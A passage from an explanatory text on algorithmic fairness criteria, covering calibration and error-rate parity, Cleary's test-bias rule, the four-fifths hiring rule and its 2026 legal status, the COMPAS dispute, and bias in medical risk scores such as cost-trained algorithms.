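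The method is more likely to fail with many groups. The common PPV has to be above every group's base rate and the common FOR below it, and each additional group can shrink the range of PPV and FOR values that all groups can achieve, until none are left. With two groups, a lender can always fall back on the base-rate score, approving everyone in the group with the higher base rate and nobody in the other.

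### Leaving some cases undecided

Canetti and colleagues avoid such lotteries by letting the algorithm pass some cases to another decision maker, such as a parole board. Each group has two thresholds. The algorithm approves people above the higher one, refuses people below the lower one and defers everyone in between. They prove that if the same scores occur in every group, some choice of thresholds equalizes both PPV and FOR among the cases the algorithm decides, though the algorithm may still need to draw lots for people at a threshold.

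In our example, the lender could keep its decisions for group 1, where the PPV is 84% and the FOR is 20%, and defer only people in group 2. In that group, it would approve the 10 people who scored 0.9 and two or three of those who scored 0.6, defer the other 37 or 38 who scored 0.6, and refuse everyone who scored 0.2.

Deferral can equalize the error rates too. The lender defers people until the remaining members of both groups have the same mix of scores, then applies one threshold to them. Here it would defer 30 people with 0.9 in group 1 and 30 with 0.6 in group 2. That leaves 10, 10 and 50 people at the three scores in each group, so every rate is the same for both groups. But the 30 people deferred in group 1 are the lender's safest applicants, and it had no doubt about them.

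On the COMPAS data, using two thresholds per group required deferring fewer than 20% of cases, but the rule was much stricter for Black defendants than for white defendants. Matching the groups' scores required deferring about 36% of all cases if the algorithm deferred only Black defendants, and about 25% if it deferred only white defendants or an equal share of each group.

The equal rates apply only to the cases the algorithm decides. Once someone has decided the rest, the impossibility theorems apply to the whole process. Canetti and colleagues suggest that the process might still be fair if the second decision maker never makes mistakes. If a better, affordable procedure is available, though, it is natural to use it for the cases hardest to judge, rather than for cases chosen to make the groups' statistics match.

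### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

A calibrated score can instead be designed so that one threshold gives decisions with equal error rates. Lazar and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Resolution in Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that a set of decisions can come from a calibrated score with threshold c exactly when, in every group, the PPV is at least c and the FOR is below c. The condition is necessary because a group's PPV is the average score of its members at or above the threshold, and its FOR is the average score of those below. It is also sufficient. If a set of decisions meets the condition, everyone approved can be given their group's PPV as a score, and everyone refused their group's FOR. These scores are calibrated, and applying the threshold c to them reproduces the decisions.

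In our example, the threshold of 0.5 approves 77% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in group 2. The lender can produce the same rates in group 1 by approving about 36 of the 40 people with 0.9, all 10 with 0.6 and about 8 of the 50 with 0.2. About 74% of those approved would repay, as would 26% of those refused. The new scores are therefore 0.74 and 0.26 in group 1, and 0.66 and 0.20 in group 2. A lender who sees only these scores and approves everyone above 0.5 will have equal error rates across the two groups.

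This is consistent with the impossibility theorems, because neither the score nor the decisions satisfy both sufficiency and separation. The new score is calibrated, but it violates separation because repayers average 0.63 in group 1 and 0.55 in group 2. The decisions have equal error rates, but their PPVs are 74% and 66%, which violates sufficiency.

The lender also makes fewer correct decisions, 73.3% instead of 77.5%, because it discards information about group 1 until that group is as hard to predict as group 2. Four people with a 90% chance of repaying now have a score of 0.26. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* warns that equalizing error rates usually requires deliberately making predictions worse in this way for the group that is easier to predict.

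The scores also work for only one threshold. If the lender moved the threshold to 0.7 because its costs changed, it would refuse everyone in group 2 and still approve 54 people in group 1.

Lazar and Vijaykumar's full method keeps more information than two scores per group. It first finds the equal error rates that cost the lender least, then makes the smallest change to the original scores that reaches those rates and keeps the scores calibrated. They tested it on an American household survey, predicting whether people would keep up with their rent, mortgage and utility bills. The groups were people with and without education beyond high school.

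| Score | Approved among those who paid (more / less educated) | Approved among those who missed payments (more / less educated) | Lender's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 79.5% / 66.1% | 34.1% / 25.5% | 0.517 |
| Calibrated, with equal error rates | 71.3% / 71.3% | 30.7% / 30.7% | 0.542 |
| Financial features only | 60.3% / 51.8% | 20.2% / 23.0% | 0.591 |

Equalizing error rates raised the lender's loss by about 5%. Leaving out over 1,000 non-financial features raised the loss by 14% and left the error rates unequal. Good payers in both groups were also less likely to get a loan.

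### Scores or decisions?

Scantamburlo and colleagues would judge the whole decision system rather than the prediction. Because decisions affect people, we should judge them by some standard of fairness, but the evidence in this section suggests that sufficiency is a poor one. To satisfy it, a lender may have to treat people with the same score differently because of their group, approve people who will probably default, or refuse its best applicants. In several of the examples, it also has to set a stricter standard for the group that was already worse off.

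Requiring sufficiency of scores has none of these effects. It does not reduce accuracy, because the best possible forecast already satisfies it, and it leaves the choice of threshold open. The same-meaning argument for sufficiency also applies more naturally to scores than to decisions. People have to interpret a score before acting on it, whereas a loan is useful to the borrower whatever an observer could infer from it.

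Sufficient scores are useful even to someone who wants the decisions to meet another criterion. Scantamburlo and colleagues think the people who build a model should give the decision maker the information needed to make fair decisions. Calibrated scores, together with group membership, are enough to work out every rule in this section, including those with equal approval rates or equal error rates. A score already adjusted for one purpose may be useless for the others.

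Whether an output is a score or a decision depends on what the person using it sees. If a judge sees only the words "high risk" or "low risk", that label is the judge's score, and it can mislead just as a number can. The court then has good reason to check whether the label means the same thing for each group. If it doesn't, giving the judge the underlying score is a better remedy than relabelling some defendants at random.

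## Follow-up studies of admission tests and criminal risk scores

Researchers check whether a score in use satisfies sufficiency by recording people's scores, waiting for the outcomes, and comparing outcomes between groups at the same score. T. Anne Cleary did this with a college admission test in the 1960s, and journalists and criminologists did it with the COMPAS reoffending score half a century later. Neither score was far from sufficiency for Black and white people. The differences in outcomes at equal scores were mostly in the opposite direction from what the scores' critics had feared.

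### Cleary's rule

*Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) defined a test as biased for members of a group if predictions based on it are consistently too high or too low for them. A better-known journal version of the report appeared in 1968. Cleary worked for the Educational Testing Service, which produced the SAT.

To apply the rule, a researcher first fits a straight line through all students' test scores and later grades:

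predicted grade = a + b × test score.

The researcher then fits a separate line for each group. If the lines coincide, a given score predicts the same grade whatever the student's race. But suppose the common line predicts an average grade of 2.5 for a score of 500, and Black students with that score average 2.7. The test under-predicts their grades, and a college that relies on it will turn away Black applicants who would have done better than some of the white students it admits. Cleary thought the word "unfair" fit this case best. If Black students with that score average 2.3, the test over-predicts their grades and errs in their favour.

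This is sufficiency for average outcomes, plus the assumption that the averages lie on a straight line. Two groups can have the same line and still differ at particular scores, for example if one group does better than predicted in the middle of the range and worse at both ends.

### Three colleges

Cleary had difficulty finding colleges with enough Black students to fit a regression line. Administrators and faculty tended to overestimate how many Black students they had, and a count showed that some colleges had too few for the analysis. Most colleges also had no record of students' race. At the first college, a state-supported institution in the East, two people classified the students from their identification photographs, and a third judge settled disagreements. Cleary then compared the results with a list from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and found that they differed on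 only six students.

The study compared the Black students at this college with two groups of white students, one sampled at random and one matched on curriculum and year. The matching was a check on the grades, since a 2.5 average may take more work in one subject than in another. The analysis also included high school class rank where possible, because colleges generally used it with the SAT.

At the two eastern colleges, Cleary found no significant difference between the lines for Black and white students. At the third college, in the Southwest, the lines differed, and the test over-predicted Black students' grades. Cleary therefore described the SAT as slightly biased in favour of Black students at one of the three colleges. She also warned that these colleges did not represent the full range of American colleges, so the results supported no general conclusion.

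Small samples are a further reason for caution. The second college had 148 Black students, 84 of whom were first-year students in liberal arts. If a study has 100 Black students whose grades typically differ from the predictions by 0.6 points, the group's average error is uncertain by about 0.12 points in either direction. The study would therefore usually fail to detect a test that under-predicted their grades by 0.1 points.

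### Why tests over-predict

Researchers continued to worry mainly about under-prediction. Temp (1971), in *Test Bias*, compared Black and white first-year students at 13 institutions, focusing on whether formulas suited to white students would predict grades that were too low for Black students. But later, larger studies found that the SAT over-predicts Black students' grades, as Hutchinson and Mitchell recount in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*. Friedman, Sacerdote and Tine (2024) compared students from richer and poorer backgrounds at highly selective American colleges and found that those with similar test scores earned similar grades.

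Over-prediction can occur even if a test measures everyone's ability equally well. Suppose that grades depend only on ability, and that average ability, on the test's own scale, is 600 in one group and 500 in another. Luck accounts for a fifth of the variance in scores within each group. A person's expected ability is then four-fifths of their score plus one-fifth of their group's average. For someone who scores 600, that is

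0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 600 = 600 in the first group, and

0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 500 = 580 in the second.

A score of 600 is well above average in the second group, so people in that group who get it are more likely to have been lucky than people in the first group who do. Any single prediction for everyone with a 600 must be too high for the second group or too low for the first. By Cleary's rule, the test is biased, although luck affects both groups equally and people of the same ability have the same chance of each score.

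The problem may also be in the grades. If teachers mark Black students too harshly, or a college gives them less support, their grades will fall below the prediction and the test will appear to favour them. Hutchinson and Mitchell suggest that the SAT may be biased, but less so than the grades. Comparing predictions with grades cannot distinguish between these explanations, so over-prediction is weak evidence that a test favours Black applicants.

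### Thorndike's and Darlington's alternatives

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that Cleary's discussion assumed that the recorded outcome was relevant, reliable and unbiased. He also thought that the fairness of a test depends on how people use it. In his view, a college or employer should select people so that the number selected, divided by the number who would succeed, is the same in every group.

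The lender from the earlier sections approves 50 people in group 1, where 50 would repay, and 20 in group 2, where 32 would repay. The ratios of approvals to repayers are 1 and 0.63, so the lender fails Thorndike's test. To pass, it could approve 12 more members of group 2, drawn by lot from the 80 with low scores. The approval rates would then equal the base rates, 50% and 32%. But 80% of the approved applicants would repay in group 1 and about 58% in group 2, which violates sufficiency. The lender would also approve 80% of the repayers in group 1 and about 58% in group 2, which violates separation.

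In 1966, the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfairness in hiring as giving people with equal chances of success unequal chances of a job. Thorndike's lottery is unfair by this definition, since a low scorer has a 15% chance of approval in group 2 and none in group 1. Thorndike accepted that a definition based on individuals' predicted performance would always conflict with one based on how outcomes are distributed between groups.

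Richard Darlington made the conflict precise in the same year by expressing four criteria as correlations. Let r(A,S) be the correlation between group and test score, r(A,Y) the correlation between group and outcome, and r(S,Y) the correlation between score and outcome. Cleary's rule implies that group tells us nothing more about the outcome once we know the score, which in terms of correlations means

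r(A,Y) = r(A,S) × r(S,Y), and so r(A,S) = r(A,Y) / r(S,Y).

If group membership instead adds no information about the score once we know the outcome, then r(A,S) = r(A,Y) × r(S,Y). Thorndike's criterion becomes r(A,S) = r(A,Y), and the fourth criterion becomes r(A,S) = 0. Hutchinson and Mitchell caution that some of these translations hold only under certain assumptions about the variables' distributions.

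Suppose two equal-sized groups differ by 0.4 standard deviations in average college grades, and the test's correlation with grades is 0.5. The table shows how far apart the groups' average test scores must be to satisfy each criterion.

| Criterion | Required gap in test scores | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary | 0.8 standard deviations | Sufficiency |
| Thorndike | 0.4 | None of the three main criteria |
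| Darlington's third | 0.2 | Separation |
| Darlington's fourth | 0 | Independence |

In the first row, Cleary's rule requires the groups to differ twice as much on the test as in their grades. The score gap must account for the whole difference in grades, and a test with a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only half a standard deviation in grades for each standard deviation in scores. A weaker test would need a larger score gap to satisfy Cleary's rule but a smaller one to satisfy separation. A test whose correlation with grades was below 0.2 could not satisfy Cleary's rule here, because r(A,S) would have to exceed 1.

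Thorndike's figure is the geometric mean of the first and third. Darlington called it a compromise that "may end up satisfying nobody", and he proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's criteria agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups do not differ in outcome. The impossibility theorems of 2016 have the same two exceptions.

In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should be selected at the same rate in every group, a criterion now called equal opportunity. The same year, Robert Linn described, without endorsing it, the requirement that selected people succeed at the same rate in every group, which is equal positive predictive value (PPV).

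### The four-fifths rule for hiring

American employment law started from a different place. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers at a higher rate than white workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Under the ruling, a practice can be unlawful because of its "disparate impact" on a group, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

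In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to help employers apply this principle. Under the guidelines (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024), a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A smaller difference may also count if it is both statistically and practically significant. A larger difference may not count if the numbers are small or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual.

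This is a test of independence with a tolerance. It compares the share of each group that an employer selects, not how well those people later perform. If our lender were an employer, it would fail, because its selection rate for group 2 is 20%, two-fifths of the 50% rate for group 1. The redlining lender would fail by more, with rates of 20% and 80%. So the rule detects redlining, which a test of sufficiency misses, but it also flags a selector that uses accurate scores and one threshold.

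Because the tolerance is a ratio, it allows larger gaps when hiring rates are higher. An employer fails if it hires 10% of men and 7.5% of women, a gap of 2.5 percentage points, but passes if it hires 90% of men and 75% of women, a gap of 15 points, even though it then rejects women two and a half times as often as men.

An employer that fails the test can still defend its procedure by validating it, and one accepted way is a follow-up study showing that scores predict important elements of job performance. The guidelines therefore combine a check on selection rates with a check on prediction. But scores can predict performance within both groups and still over- or under-predict it for one of them, so this kind of validation is a weaker requirement than sufficiency. Where two procedures are about equally valid, under the guidelines the employer should use the one with less adverse impact.

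### The rule's standing in 2026

The rule was still in the regulations in 2026, but the federal government had largely turned against it. Stemler and Prenkert (2026), in *The EEOC's Identity Crisis*, report that the commission halted its investigations of workers' disparate-impact claims. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in an opinion dated 9 June, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that liability for unequal results alone pushes employers to take race into account to avoid being sued.

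The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, outperformed others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. The lender faced a similar conflict when it tried to equalize approval rates while keeping its scores.

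The Office of Legal Counsel would also presume that aptitude tests and SAT scores are job-related, and it considers the current rules on validation studies unlawful. Its opinion does not bind courts, but if they adopted this view, employers would have less legal reason to carry out the follow-up studies that could reveal over- or under-prediction.

Other agencies have begun to act on it. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the government's personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules from 31 July. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC sent its proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the EEOC appears not to have published one by early December.

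Disparate-impact claims would survive rescission. The law firm Ogletree explains that Congress wrote that liability into the statute in 1991, and that workers and state agencies can still enforce it. But employers would lose an officially approved way to prove that a test is job-related. Ogletree advises them to keep their validation records, since courts may keep using the same principles.

### The COMPAS dispute

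The best-known follow-up study of a criminal risk score is *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in 2016 by the American news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. The outcome was a new arrest within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations.

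COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the company that sold the test, Northpointe, labeled scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined the medium and high labels into one category of higher risk, because Northpointe's own guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in both. The results for Black and white defendants were:

| | Black: rearrested | Black: not rearrested | White: rearrested | White: not rearrested |
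|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 1,369 | 805 | 505 | 349 |
| Low risk | 532 | 990 | 461 | 1,139 |

ProPublica grouped defendants by whether they were rearrested and found that COMPAS's errors favoured white defendants in both groups. Among people who were not rearrested, COMPAS had labeled 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher-risk. Among people who were rearrested, it had labeled 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low-risk.

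Northpointe's researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan replied in the same year by comparing rearrest rates among defendants with the same label. Among people labeled higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were rearrested. Among people labeled low-risk, the rates were 35% and 29%. They argued that a label should carry about the same chance of rearrest for both races, and that the labels met this standard.

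| Share of people | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested who had the higher-risk label | 45% | 23% |
| Rearrested who had the low-risk label | 28% | 48% |
| With the higher-risk label who were not rearrested | 37% | 41% |
| With the low-risk label who were rearrested | 35% | 29% |

COMPAS labeled the 805 Black defendants in the top row of counts higher-risk, but they did not reoffend. They are 45% of the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend and 37% of the 2,174 labeled higher-risk. The 349 corresponding white defendants are 23% of 1,488 and 41% of 854. ProPublica tested separation by comparing 45% with 23%, and Northpointe tested sufficiency for a yes-or-no label by comparing 37% with 41%. Both sides' arithmetic was correct. Because the base rates differed, similar predictive values made unequal error rates unavoidable, as Chouldechova's identity shows.

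ProPublica had in fact printed the predictive values alongside the error rates. The dispute was over which of them showed bias.

### A further comparison by ProPublica

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk label, after accounting for age, sex, criminal history, the seriousness of the charge and later rearrest. This figure comes from a regression and applies to a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no later arrest. His estimated chance of a higher-risk label is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black.

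Because the comparison holds later rearrest fixed, it tests a version of separation with added controls. A score that satisfied sufficiency could fail this test, for example if it used information that predicts rearrest but was not among the controls, as COMPAS does with some questionnaire answers. The result shows that the labels are related to race in a way the listed factors do not explain, but not that Black defendants' labels overstated their chance of rearrest.

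### Did COMPAS satisfy sufficiency?

The labels nearly met sufficiency. At the higher-risk label, the 4-point difference between the races was about as large as chance might produce. At the low-risk label, the difference was 6 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. The sufficiency gap was 2.3 percentage points, compared with a separation gap of 9.8 points.

The remaining difference is the opposite of the one critics feared. Black defendants were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants with the same label, so COMPAS under-predicted rearrest for Black defendants relative to white defendants. ProPublica found the same in a model that followed people over time. Its estimates imply that, at any given moment, Black defendants were about 32% more likely to be rearrested than white defendants among people with low scores, 11% more likely among those with medium scores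 and 9% more likely among those with high scores.

One reason is that the labels are broad. White defendants' scores were concentrated at the low end, while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly, so Black defendants labeled "low" had higher scores on average than white defendants with the same label. Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Christopher Lowenkamp avoided this problem in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (2016) by using the scores themselves. They fitted models that predicted rearrest from the score, race and the interaction between them, to test whether an extra point on the scale raised the chance of rearrest more for one race. They found no significant difference and concluded that ProPublica had not shown bias.

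Their method is close to Cleary's, with a curve for the probability of arrest instead of a line for grades. But groups with equal slopes can still differ by a constant amount at every score, which would also violate sufficiency. Random error in the scores would produce such a difference. In the SAT example, people's true ability was closer to their own group's average than their scores suggested. Black defendants had a higher rearrest rate, so the same effect would make them somewhat more likely to be rearrested than white defendants with the same scores.

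### A mistake in the data

ProPublica meant to count only people it could follow for two years. Matias Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that it had applied this rule only to people who were not rearrested. As a result, ProPublica kept over 40% more rearrested people than it should have. The two-year rearrest rate was 45% in the published data and 36% after Barenstein's correction.

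The mistake affects Northpointe's figures more than ProPublica's. If we remove 30% of the rearrested people in each cell of the table, the share of higher-risk defendants who were rearrested falls from 63% to 54% for Black defendants and from 59% to 50% for white defendants. The false positive and false negative rates do not change, because each is calculated among people with the same outcome. The gap of about 4 points between the races at the higher-risk label also remains, so the argument between the two sides is much the same with corrected data, but the risk attached to each label is lower. Many later experiments on fairness have used these records, and their estimates of absolute risk may be too high.

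### Women, Hispanic defendants and other scores

COMPAS was much further from sufficiency for sex than for race, as we saw earlier from the women and men who scored seven. ProPublica estimated a similar gap among people labeled high-risk: 47.5% of the women and 61.2% of the men were rearrested within two years. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

*The Biased Algorithm* (Hamilton, 2019) analysed the Broward records and concluded that COMPAS is not well calibrated for Hispanic defendants and overstates their risk. ProPublica's published counts are too coarse to confirm this, because they combine Hispanic, Asian, Native American and other defendants into one group of 1,064 people. Of those labeled higher-risk in this group, 56% were rearrested, compared with 59% of white defendants with the same label, but the group's figure is based on only 289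 people, so the difference could easily be chance. Even so, Hamilton's result shows why testing a score on Black and white defendants is not enough when courts use it on everyone.

Studies of other scores have also produced mixed results. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp (2016) examined about 34,000 federal offenders and a score that probation officers use to set levels of supervision. Black offenders had higher scores on average, but Skeem and Lowenkamp did not attribute the difference to bias. A 2021 Justice Department review of PATTERN, a score that helps decide which federal prisoners can earn early release, found that it over-predicted reoffending for many Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners. COMPAS nearly satisfied sufficiency for Black and white defendants in one Florida county, but we can't infer from that how another score will perform elsewhere.

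Independent checks of criminal risk scores were rare when ProPublica began its work. Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh reviewed 19 American risk tools in 2013 and found that most had been tested in only one or two validity studies in the United States, often by the tool's developers.

### Arrests are not crimes

All these studies compare scores with recorded arrests. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, the records will overstate that group's reoffending relative to the other's. Suppose that half of the people with a certain score reoffend in each of two groups, and police arrest 80% of reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. The recorded rates would be 40% and 30%, so a score that correctly gave both groups the same risk would fail a test of sufficiency, while one that reproduced the difference in policing would pass.

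Black defendants were rearrested at a higher rate than white defendants at each COMPAS label. This may be because COMPAS understated their risk of offending relative to white defendants, or because police watched them more closely. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the Broward data.

The records had ordinary errors as well. When ProPublica checked 400 of its matches by hand, it found that 3.75% were wrong.

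### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Cleary could compare the grades only of students who had enrolled. If the college chose them using something besides the test, the test can satisfy sufficiency among applicants but not among enrolled students. Suppose that, among applicants with a score of 600, half of each group have strong essays and half have weak ones. In both groups, 80% of those with strong essays would graduate and 40% of those with weak essays would, so the overall rate is 60%. The college admits all of these applicants from group 1 but only those with strong essays from group 2. Among its students with a 600, 60% of group 1 and 80% of group 2 graduate.

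A researcher who studied only these students would conclude that the test under-predicts for group 2, but the actual cause is the college's higher standard for that group. Different admission standards can also hide a real difference. If the test over-predicted for group 2, stricter reading of that group's essays could raise its graduation rate just enough to make the test look fair.

Courts create the same problem when they detain people. A defendant in jail has little opportunity to be arrested for a new offence. If a study counts him as not rearrested, his score will seem too high. If the study leaves him out, it describes only the people whom judges released. Judges may have relied on facts that the score doesn't include, and may have weighed those facts differently for different groups.

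The score can also affect the outcome it predicts. A high score may lead to closer supervision, which may keep someone out of trouble or reveal minor violations. A follow-up study records what happened to people after officials acted on their scores, but a judge deciding on release needs to know what would happen if the person went free.

### Equal rates and just decisions

Even with complete and accurate outcomes, we could check only whether a score predicts equally well on average for each group, not whether it predicts well enough for the decision. COMPAS correctly ranks the risk of two randomly chosen defendants about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate is nearly the same for Black defendants (62.3%) and white defendants (62.5%). Northpointe itself had cited 70% as the usual standard for satisfactory accuracy.

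Among defendants of each race who were labeled higher-risk, more than a third were not rearrested within two years. That may be acceptable if the label leads to an offer of drug treatment or help finding work, but it is much harder to accept if the label leads to months in jail before trial. The rates in the table are the same in both cases, so the labels satisfy sufficiency equally well whichever way a court uses them.

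## Medical risk scores and outcomes that are recorded wrongly

Doctors often read a risk score as a probability and treat patients whose risk is above a certain level. If the score understates one group's risk, some members of that group miss treatment that would help them. Sufficiency is therefore a natural requirement in medicine, provided the recorded outcome is the one that matters for treatment and the records are equally accurate for every group.

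### Treating above a threshold

Suppose a score predicts whether a patient will develop heart disease in the next ten years. A preventive drug has a net benefit of 9 units for someone who would otherwise develop the disease, and a net harm of 1 unit, from side effects, for someone who would not. For a patient with risk p, the average net benefit is 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1, which is positive if p is above 10%. A clinic therefore treats everyone who scores above 10%.

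The score is accurate for group 1, but for group 2 it is only two-thirds of the true risk. Of 1,000 people in group 1 with a score of 8%, 80 will develop heart disease, and treating all 1,000 would do more harm than good (80 × 9 − 920 = −200). Of 1,000 people in group 2 with the same score, 120 will develop it, and treating them all would do more good than harm (120 × 9 − 880 = 200). The clinic treats neither group, so group 2 misses treatment that would benefit it overall.

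Members of group 2 get the drug only if their true risk is above 15%. That threshold would make sense if the side effects were about 1.6 times as bad for them as for group 1. Long's argument about the judge who misreads a score of 8 applies here too, and it is stronger because the doctor acts on the patient's behalf. Loi and Heitz thought that sufficiency suits people who use scores to make their own choices, and a patient deciding with her doctor whether to take a drug is close to that case.

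*A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) connects the threshold argument to the best forecast for each group, E[Y | X, A]. If the benefits and harms of treatment depend only on the outcome, applying one threshold to this forecast gives the best decisions for every group. The best forecast always satisfies sufficiency, so a score that violates sufficiency must be worse than the best forecast for at least one group.

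The argument for a single threshold fails if treatment works differently in the two groups. If the drug were worth only 4 to members of group 2 who would otherwise develop heart disease, their threshold should be 20%, no matter how accurate the score is.

### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

American health systems use commercial scores to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used scores, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified for the programme patients in the top 3% of scores, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

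The score did not use race. Its developers trained it on insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs the following year, because they assumed that sicker patients cost more. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and white patients with the same score, first on their costs and then on their health.

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
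| Average cost the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score came close to sufficiency for cost, with differences of only 3% to 4%, but failed badly for health. Black patients at the cut-off for automatic identification had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. Laboratory results and vital signs showed that, across the range of scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, worse-controlled diabetes, and more severe kidney problems and anaemia.

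The two results are compatible because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes for the gap, such as difficulty getting to appointments, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

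### How much difference a better outcome would make

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on the programme by simulating a correction. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This figure is probably higher than any real score would produce. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a score can only predict, and its swaps gave no places to sick white patients below the cut-off. The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each model predicted, and this experiment is a better guide. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

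| Outcome used for training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black share of those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the patients it ranked highest. The model trained on illness was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so a hospital has to decide which group the programme is for. The hospital wants to know who will benefit most from extra care, and neither outcome quite measures that. The emergency and hospital costs may come closer, because these programmes work mainly by preventing crises.

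Doctors did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The score's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers retrained the model to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. They used the same training method and the same inputs, which did not include race.

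### Why adding race can make a score worse

An auditor who had only the cost records might have tried to improve the score by adding race, since adding sex was the way to satisfy sufficiency in the earlier example of the advertiser looking for programmers. But adding a group attribute can do harm when the score predicts the wrong outcome.

Suppose a hospital knows how many illnesses each patient has, and two groups have equal numbers of patients with each number of illnesses. The hospital spends $1,000 per illness on group 1 and $800 on group 2. A cost model that doesn't use group membership predicts $900 per illness, so everyone with five illnesses scores $4,500. This score violates sufficiency for cost, because those patients cost $5,000 in group 1 and $4,000 in group 2. But it satisfies sufficiency for health, because everyone with the same score has the same number of illnesses.

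If the model also uses group membership, it predicts cost exactly. Patients with a score of $4,000 then have four illnesses in group 1 and five in group 2, so the score satisfies sufficiency for cost but violates it for health.

Mhasawade and colleagues found much the same pattern in an artificial dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues released to mimic their patient records. A model without race violated sufficiency for both cost and chronic illness. Adding race equalised costs at the 55th percentile but widened the gap in illness. Leaving race out does not guarantee that a score avoids such a gap either. The commercial score left it out, but its inputs included the previous year's costs, which probably already reflected the lower spending on Black patients.

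They call a recorded outcome a biased proxy if the best forecast of it violates sufficiency for the true outcome. Cost is a biased proxy for health because race affects spending even among people who are equally ill. They treat the number of chronic illnesses as an unbiased proxy, but this is an approximation. Doctors can record only the illnesses they find, and Black patients in the hospital data made fewer outpatient visits. If doctors missed more illnesses in Black patients, the true gap in health was larger than the study reported.

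### What wrong labels do to sufficiency

Even when a score predicts the right outcome instead of cost, that outcome can be recorded wrongly. In *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias*, Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi (2025) study label bias, in which outcomes are recorded wrongly at different rates in different groups. They give the example of heart disease, which doctors miss more often in women than in men. They assume that the chance of an error depends only on a person's group and true outcome.

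Let m be the share of true cases that the records miss in a group, and e the share of healthy people whom they wrongly list as cases. Among members of the group with a certain score, let t be the true rate of the outcome and r the recorded rate. Then

r = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)e, and so t = (r − e)/(1 − m − e).

Suppose doctors miss a quarter of heart disease cases in men and half in women, but make no false diagnoses. A score trained on their records satisfies sufficiency for diagnosed disease, so among patients who score 6%, 6% of the men and 6% of the women have a diagnosis. But the true rates are 0.06/0.75 = 8% for the men and 0.06/0.5 = 12% for the women. A clinic that prescribes a drug at a risk of 10% or more would treat neither group, although the women would benefit from the drug.

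The same records would make an accurate score look biased, as arrest records can. If the true rate were 12% for both women and men with a score of 12%, the records would show 6% for the women and 9% for the men.

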